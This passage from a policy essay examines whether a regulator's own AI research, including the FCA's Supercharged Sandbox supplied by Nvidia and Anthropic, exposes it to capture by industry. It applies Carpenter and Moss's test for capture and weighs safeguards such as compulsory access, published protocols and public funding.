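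For substantive rules, lawmakers could agree in advance on what follows from each result of an experiment. Abramowicz and colleagues call this a self-executing experiment. People who disagree about the facts may all accept this, since each expects the result to prove them right. But the law has to rely on a simple measure chosen before anyone has seen the data, and companies might aim for the measure instead of the goal behind it.

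France's law on video surveillance could have ended each of the software's eight uses unless at least half of the alerts for that use were genuine. Most of the national railway's alerts for abandoned objects were false, so that use would have ended without another vote. Ministers could then have asked Parliament to extend only the uses that met the threshold.

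## Does doing its own research expose a regulator to capture by industry?

Companies can influence a rule by shaping the research behind it. A regulator studying AI may need a company's model, data, computers or former staff, which gives the company a chance to affect what the regulator learns. Regulatory capture, strictly defined, is harder to prove than such influence, though people often use the term for both.

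### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the best-known claim about capture in 1971. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can protect people who already do a job from new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future*, which opposes special laws for new technologies, quotes Stigler's line.

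Stigler thought researchers could work out a law's real purpose by finding out who gained from it. But almost every regulation moves money from some people to others, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, a search for winners nearly always succeeds. If a government required expensive safety tests for AI models, the largest developers would gain an advantage over rivals that could not afford the tests, even if officials had thought only of public safety.

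Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should provide three things:

1. A standard for the public interest, stated clearly enough for critics to show that it is wrong.
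2. Evidence that policy moved away from that standard and towards the industry's interest.
3. Evidence that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

An industry's motive to capture a regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often cited as proof that the railways captured the commission, contains only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome.

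A rule that suits an industry doesn't prove that the industry captured the regulator. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies for broadcasting, and many historians attributed the decision to existing stations that wanted to keep rivals out. In their chapter *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence of this. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

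The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use the aims that legislators have written into law. This gives critics a definite standard for judging a regulator's decisions, but it works badly if the industry also influenced the law.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule produces £100 million a year in public benefits and costs £60 million. If industry influence reduces the benefits by £10 million, the public still gains £30 million a year. If it reduces them by £50 million, the public loses £10 million a year and would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Carpenter and Moss would call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture. They expect weak capture to be fairly common and suspect that strong capture is rare.

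Stigler mostly worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think companies now more often seek weaker rules or lax enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. As a possible example, they cite US federal bank regulators who ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Corrosive capture is especially hard to detect in AI policy, because a rule that officials decide not to write leaves no text to examine.

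### Influence without bribes or threats

Companies can affect a regulator's decisions without offering or threatening anything. One way is information capture, in which companies flood regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues credit this idea to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. Another is cultural capture, a term from the law professor James Kwak. Officials who deal with an industry every day may come to believe that its agenda is best for the public. They would then favour the industry sincerely, and might not notice that their views had changed. Carpenter and Moss accept that this is plausible but want the same proof as for any other kind of capture, including evidence that companies deliberately tried to change officials' outlook.

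The evidence on how industry influences AI policy comes mostly from people who have observed it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. The table shows the channels of influence they identified most often.

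| Channel | Interviews in which it came up (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Capture of academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Capture of the media | 7 |

These figures record what experts notice and don't measure how often a channel changes a rule. Still, they suggest a limit to what a regulator's own research can do. A laboratory can check a company's figures, which helps with managing information, but it helps much less if companies have already persuaded ministers which questions matter.

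Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news articles published around large global AI events. They found 27 established patterns of what they call corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are a good source on what companies try to do but a weaker one on whether it works, because a reporter can rarely find out what a regulator would have decided otherwise.

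### Two opposed arguments

Some people think a regulator's own research is the best protection against capture. Their argument has four steps:

1. A regulator that cannot check a company's account of its product has to rely on it.
2. The more complex the product, the more the regulator relies on the company.
3. Staff, data and tools of its own allow the regulator to check.
4. A regulator that does its own research will therefore write rules that depend less on what companies want.

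The political scientist Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn about its subject only by monitoring a firm's efforts to regulate itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm prefers. This can happen even if officials are honest and care only about the public, so it is not necessarily capture. In an earlier chapter, McCarty argued that relying on industry may sometimes be better for the public than either banning an activity or leaving it unregulated.

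The opposite argument is that research makes a regulator more dependent on industry:

1. To study advanced AI, a regulator needs access to models, data on their use, computing power and skilled people.
2. Only the industry has enough of these.
3. Companies can set conditions on what they supply, or stop supplying it.
4. A regulator that needs a company's help has a reason not to upset it, and staff who work closely with companies may adopt their views.
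5. Research can therefore pull the rules towards the industry.

Both arguments can hold, but for different research. The FCA's experiment on credit decisions used members of the public and credit files the regulator already held, so no lender could influence it by withholding anything. The AI Security Institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The FCA's live tests are somewhere in between. They are a useful way for the regulator to see how firms manage their own AI systems, but they also put it in a position close to that of the agency in McCarty's model, which learns only what it can see of the firm's own efforts.

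The fourth step of the second argument is the weakest, because a regulator or institute may need a company and still publish findings that embarrass it. The AI Security Institute published its worrying results on OpenAI's models despite relying on voluntary access. But outsiders can't see the results that an institute softened or left out, so a few unfavourable publications don't show that it is free of industry influence. Scholars also disagree about whether closeness to industry is bad in itself. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) discusses an optimistic literature on the subject alongside the harsher view of campaigners such as Ralph Nader's associates, who saw the US Food and Drug Administration as a puppet of industry.

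### Who supplies the FCA's sandbox

Firms build early versions of AI systems in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, and AI companies supply some of what it runs on. The FCA announced the sandbox in June 2025 as a collaboration with Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most advanced AI. The first group of firms used it from September 2025 to January 2026.

Nvidia provided computing power and software for preparing data, building models and creating AI agents. In July 2026 the FCA announced that Anthropic would also give the second group access to its Claude models, including Claude Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code. That group started on 13 July and has access until 31 December.

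The sandbox is meant to inform policy as well as help firms. *Supercharged Sandbox* (2025), the FCA's participation pack for the first group, lists "regulatory learning to inform future AI policy considerations" among the scheme's goals. Each firm had to give the FCA a final testing report. Nvidia and Anthropic are therefore helping to run a scheme from which the FCA hopes to learn how to regulate AI, although neither is an ordinary financial firm under FCA supervision.

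A third supplier, NayaOne, provides the platform itself under a contract the FCA awarded after a tender. According to Find a Tender (2022), the UK government's procurement site, the price was £1,023,660 before VAT for three years, or about £341,000 a year. The FCA could extend the contract twice, for a year each time, at £323,200 a year. The first three years began on 6 October 2022 (Contracts Finder, 2022).

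The FCA's sandbox page lists no prices or contract terms for Nvidia or Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies donated their products, sold them at a discount or charged full price. Outsiders also cannot tell whether either company can see what participants build or comment on what the FCA learns.

Both suppliers have a commercial reason to take part, since firms that build a prototype with a company's tools may later pay for them. In its general software licence, NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right to end free offers, after which its standard charges apply. This licence is not the sandbox contract, but it shows how a free trial can produce customers. When the sandbox launched, an Nvidia manager said the sandbox would support "industry-wide growth and efficiency", according to Investment International's *UK FCA deploys new sandbox for AI playtime*. Wanting customers does not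 point towards capture, though wanting weaker rules would.

### Five ways influence could enter

The choice of participants affects what a regulator sees. The FCA accepted 22 of 132 applicants for the first group in its sandbox and 21 of 199 for the second, so companies cannot simply place themselves in it. But the criteria on the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page favour products that are innovative, use AI in a substantial way and could benefit consumers, firms or markets. A researcher who wanted to show that an existing AI product harms customers would fit these criteria badly, so the FCA will hear mostly from people who want to use more AI.

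The FCA can reply that it looks for harm through supervision and enforcement, and that it has no reason to spend time on products that promise no benefit. The second sandbox group also included the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity. Repeated contact with the same firms may matter more. Scottish Widows took part in both rounds of AI Live Testing and in that sandbox group. Such regular contact could produce cultural capture, but the company may equally have taken part only because it is keen on AI.

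Supplied tools could also narrow what the FCA learns. If many participants build on Claude, the FCA will find out more about Claude's strengths and faults than about those of rival models. Staff may come to treat one developer's way of building AI agents as normal. The Mills Review warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers, and the sandbox could deepen it.

Tests can be even less representative without supplied computing power than with it. In the EU's Covenance pilot, for example, computing costs limited the number of tests. Free or cheap computing lets small firms and charities take part, and the FCA could get it from several competing suppliers to reduce the influence of any one of them.

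Hiring from firms can increase or reduce the risk of capture. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecommunications commissioner who was a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that suited the industry and, just over a year later, became a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in this case but not proven. Officials' future jobs are probably a greater risk than their past ones, because officials who hope to join a company have a reason to please it, while those who have left one bring knowledge that helps the regulator question it.

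The best evidence that expertise protects an agency from capture is a comparison by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, summarised by Moss and Carpenter. Three US public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, were more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers, which Cuéllar attributes partly to their scientific expertise. The comparison covers only four agencies, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot show how much of the difference in independence came from expertise. McCarty recommends training and career paths that make key officials' prospects less dependent on industry. This would be expensive for AI regulators, because companies pay far more than government does.

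Companies may also have a say in what a regulator publishes, as they do over exit reports under the EU's AI Act. In the first round of the FCA's sandbox, firms gave the regulator their testing reports privately and then presented their work at a "demo day". The audience was to include regulators and "industry sponsors", according to the participation pack. The FCA did not promise in the pack to publish the reports. Firms naturally show what worked at a public demonstration, so outsiders are more likely to hear about successes than failures.

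Some secrecy is reasonable, because few firms would test an unfinished product if competitors could read the results. A regulator can let a company correct factual errors and remove trade secrets without letting it veto the conclusions. Norway publishes every exit report, which may be harder to do where most participants are private firms.

A duty to promote growth may be the strongest influence of the five. Since 2023 the FCA has had a secondary legal objective to support the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy. When the FCA announced Anthropic's support, Jessica Rusu called this kind of help for firms "central to our commitment to supporting economic growth". The announcement also repeated the FCA's promise to the Prime Minister to avoid additional regulations for AI. If a trial's results are ambiguous, a regulator under pressure to support growth has a reason to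 interpret them favourably.

But Parliament chose that objective, and elected governments are entitled to want growth. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elections and legislation is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that a regulator starts itself. Their book includes a study of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency many people blamed for the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The study found that some of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Norwegian officials felt a milder version of this conflict when they tried to both help and police firms.

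A growth duty could weaken AI rules without any company lobbying the regulator. Better rules on gifts and hiring would not prevent this. Parliament would have to change the duty, or make clearer how much consumer protection the FCA may give up for growth.

### Has anyone captured the FCA's sandbox?

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to the Supercharged Sandbox. They allow the test to cover interests outside the regulated industry, so it can include technology suppliers.

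| What the test requires | What is publicly known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for the public interest | The FCA's legal objectives, which include consumer protection and, since 2023, growth | How the FCA weighs them in decisions about AI |
| A shift away from that standard | The FCA has undertaken to avoid additional AI regulations | A decision the FCA would have made differently without the sandbox |
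| Industry intent and action that caused the shift | Nvidia and Anthropic supply tools and have a commercial interest in AI's spread | The contracts, and any contact between the suppliers and the staff who write policy |

The public evidence does not show capture. The FCA gave its undertaking on AI regulation before it announced Anthropic's support, so that support cannot explain the undertaking. Lawmakers' growth objective and ministers' wishes also explain it more simply than the sandbox does.

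The FCA's later behaviour is slight evidence against capture. Within five months of announcing Anthropic's support, it had asked chatbot providers for clear disclaimers and published expectations on AI agents that cover technology providers. Anthropic is both a chatbot provider and a technology provider, and might have preferred the FCA to do neither. But a polite request and a non-binding document place little burden on a company, so a regulator that wanted to stay on good terms with its suppliers could have issued both.

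A firmer verdict would need the agreements with both companies, the value of what they supplied, and a record of who proposed the arrangement. It would also need drafts of FCA policy from before and after the companies got involved, and a comparison of how the FCA treats its suppliers and their competitors. Anyone could request many of these records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the FCA might withhold commercially sensitive parts.

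Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, because companies rarely document an intention to weaken rules. They prefer this to finding capture where there is none, because they think people see capture too often. Their test is a good standard for accusing a regulator, but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. Courts, for example, usually expect judges to step aside from cases involving their own financial interests, even without proof of bias.

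### What each safeguard would block

Compulsory access would stop companies from refusing a test, choosing which version of a model a regulator sees, or withdrawing when results look bad. The European Commission already has this power over general-purpose models. The main drawback may be that companies do less research. In McCarty's 2017 model, a firm invests less in regulating itself if the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use the investment against it. An AI company might similarly run fewer internal safety tests if a regulator could seize the results. A legal duty to run a minimum set of tests would reduce this problem. A regulator would also need staff who can test a model, or access would be of little use.

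Publishing protocols in advance would stop a regulator from changing its measures under pressure once results come in, as Utah did when it agreed with Doctronic to postpone measuring economic and health outcomes. It costs little, but it takes time and makes it harder to respond to surprises. Companies could also adjust their systems to do well on the published tests, though a regulator can prevent most of this by publishing the measures and the pass mark but keeping the test questions secret.

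Outside referees can catch bias in a study's analysis, but they usually see the study too late to change a biased research question. The FCA already uses them for some of its research, which causes some delay. Their independence is less certain in AI, where companies fund a lot of academic work. The economist Luigi Zingales has asked whether academic economists are open to capture, and ten of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the same concern about AI researchers. Referees should at least declare who pays for their work.

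Seats for consumer groups would help most when a regulator is choosing what to test, because these groups may ask for tests that no company would propose. They might want to know, for instance, what happens to customers who cannot use a bank's AI system at all. Daniel Schwarcz, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, found that such schemes work best when representatives share a clear purpose and have both legitimacy and expertise. Few consumer groups employ people who can question an AI developer, so someone would have to pay for technical staff. Otherwise a company could cite the groups' presence as approval of a test they had not understood.

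Separating advisers from enforcers would make it harder for friendly relations in a sandbox to soften an inspection, but enforcers might then not hear about the problems advisers discover. It also requires enough people for two teams, which is difficult for an authority as small as Norway's. Theorists disagree about whether to go further and split the work between regulators. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing information between regulators makes collusion with industry harder. McCarty's work suggests that each regulator would have less expertise and rely more on companies. Where AI specialists are scarce, it is probably better to keep them in one organisation and publish what they learn.

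Public funding would remove the need for industry-supplied tools. The FCA pays a modest sum for the platform under its contract with NayaOne, but the full cost of funding the work publicly is unknown without the price of the computing power and AI models. Governments can find much larger sums when they consider testing important. Araujo and colleagues put the UK's funding for its AI institute at around £100 million.

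Industry could also fund the research without any company gaining influence over it. The FCA runs on compulsory fees from the firms it regulates, so no bank can threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a study. A company that donates software, however, can withdraw it. If the FCA can't afford to pay for everything, it could publish the terms and value of what companies supply and invite rival suppliers to take part. These steps would cost very little and make favouritism much easier to spot.

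### Research that serves the regulator

A regulator's research can also favour the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people should think carefully about the incentives of any central AI regulator. An agency can argue for more staff and wider powers if it finds a new danger, and may lose funding if it finds nothing. Even without inventing results, officials may study the subjects most likely to justify their work.

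The Mills Review shows how hard it is to judge such cases. An FCA executive director led it, and its recommendations included expanding the FCA's AI Lab and reviewing the boundary of what the FCA regulates. Both may be sensible, but the FCA asked the question, did much of the research, and would receive the extra staff and powers. The same recommendations would have been more persuasive from an outside evaluator.

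The bias can also favour less regulation. Carpenter and Moss criticise a 2002 study by Simeon Djankov, then at the World Bank, and colleagues. The study found that strict rules on starting a business brought no visible social benefits. Djankov and other World Bank staff later set up a programme that recommended and tracked deregulation around the world. An institution that has built a programme on a finding has much less reason to look for evidence against that finding.

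Groups outside the AI industry also have reasons to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists some whose income AI may threaten, including schools and universities, healthcare providers, lawyers and media companies. For example, a regulator studying whether an AI system gives good legal advice might depend on lawyers to mark the answers. Lawyers know the subject best, but they would also lose work if the system passed. The regulator could reduce this bias by mixing in answers from human lawyers and not telling the markers which are which.

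Compulsory access and public funding make a regulator less dependent on companies, but they could make this problem worse by giving the regulator more power and money to defend. Advance protocols, outside referees and published data limit both kinds of bias because they let people with different interests check the same work. For example, a bank could look for mistakes that exaggerate a danger, and a consumer group for mistakes that hide one.
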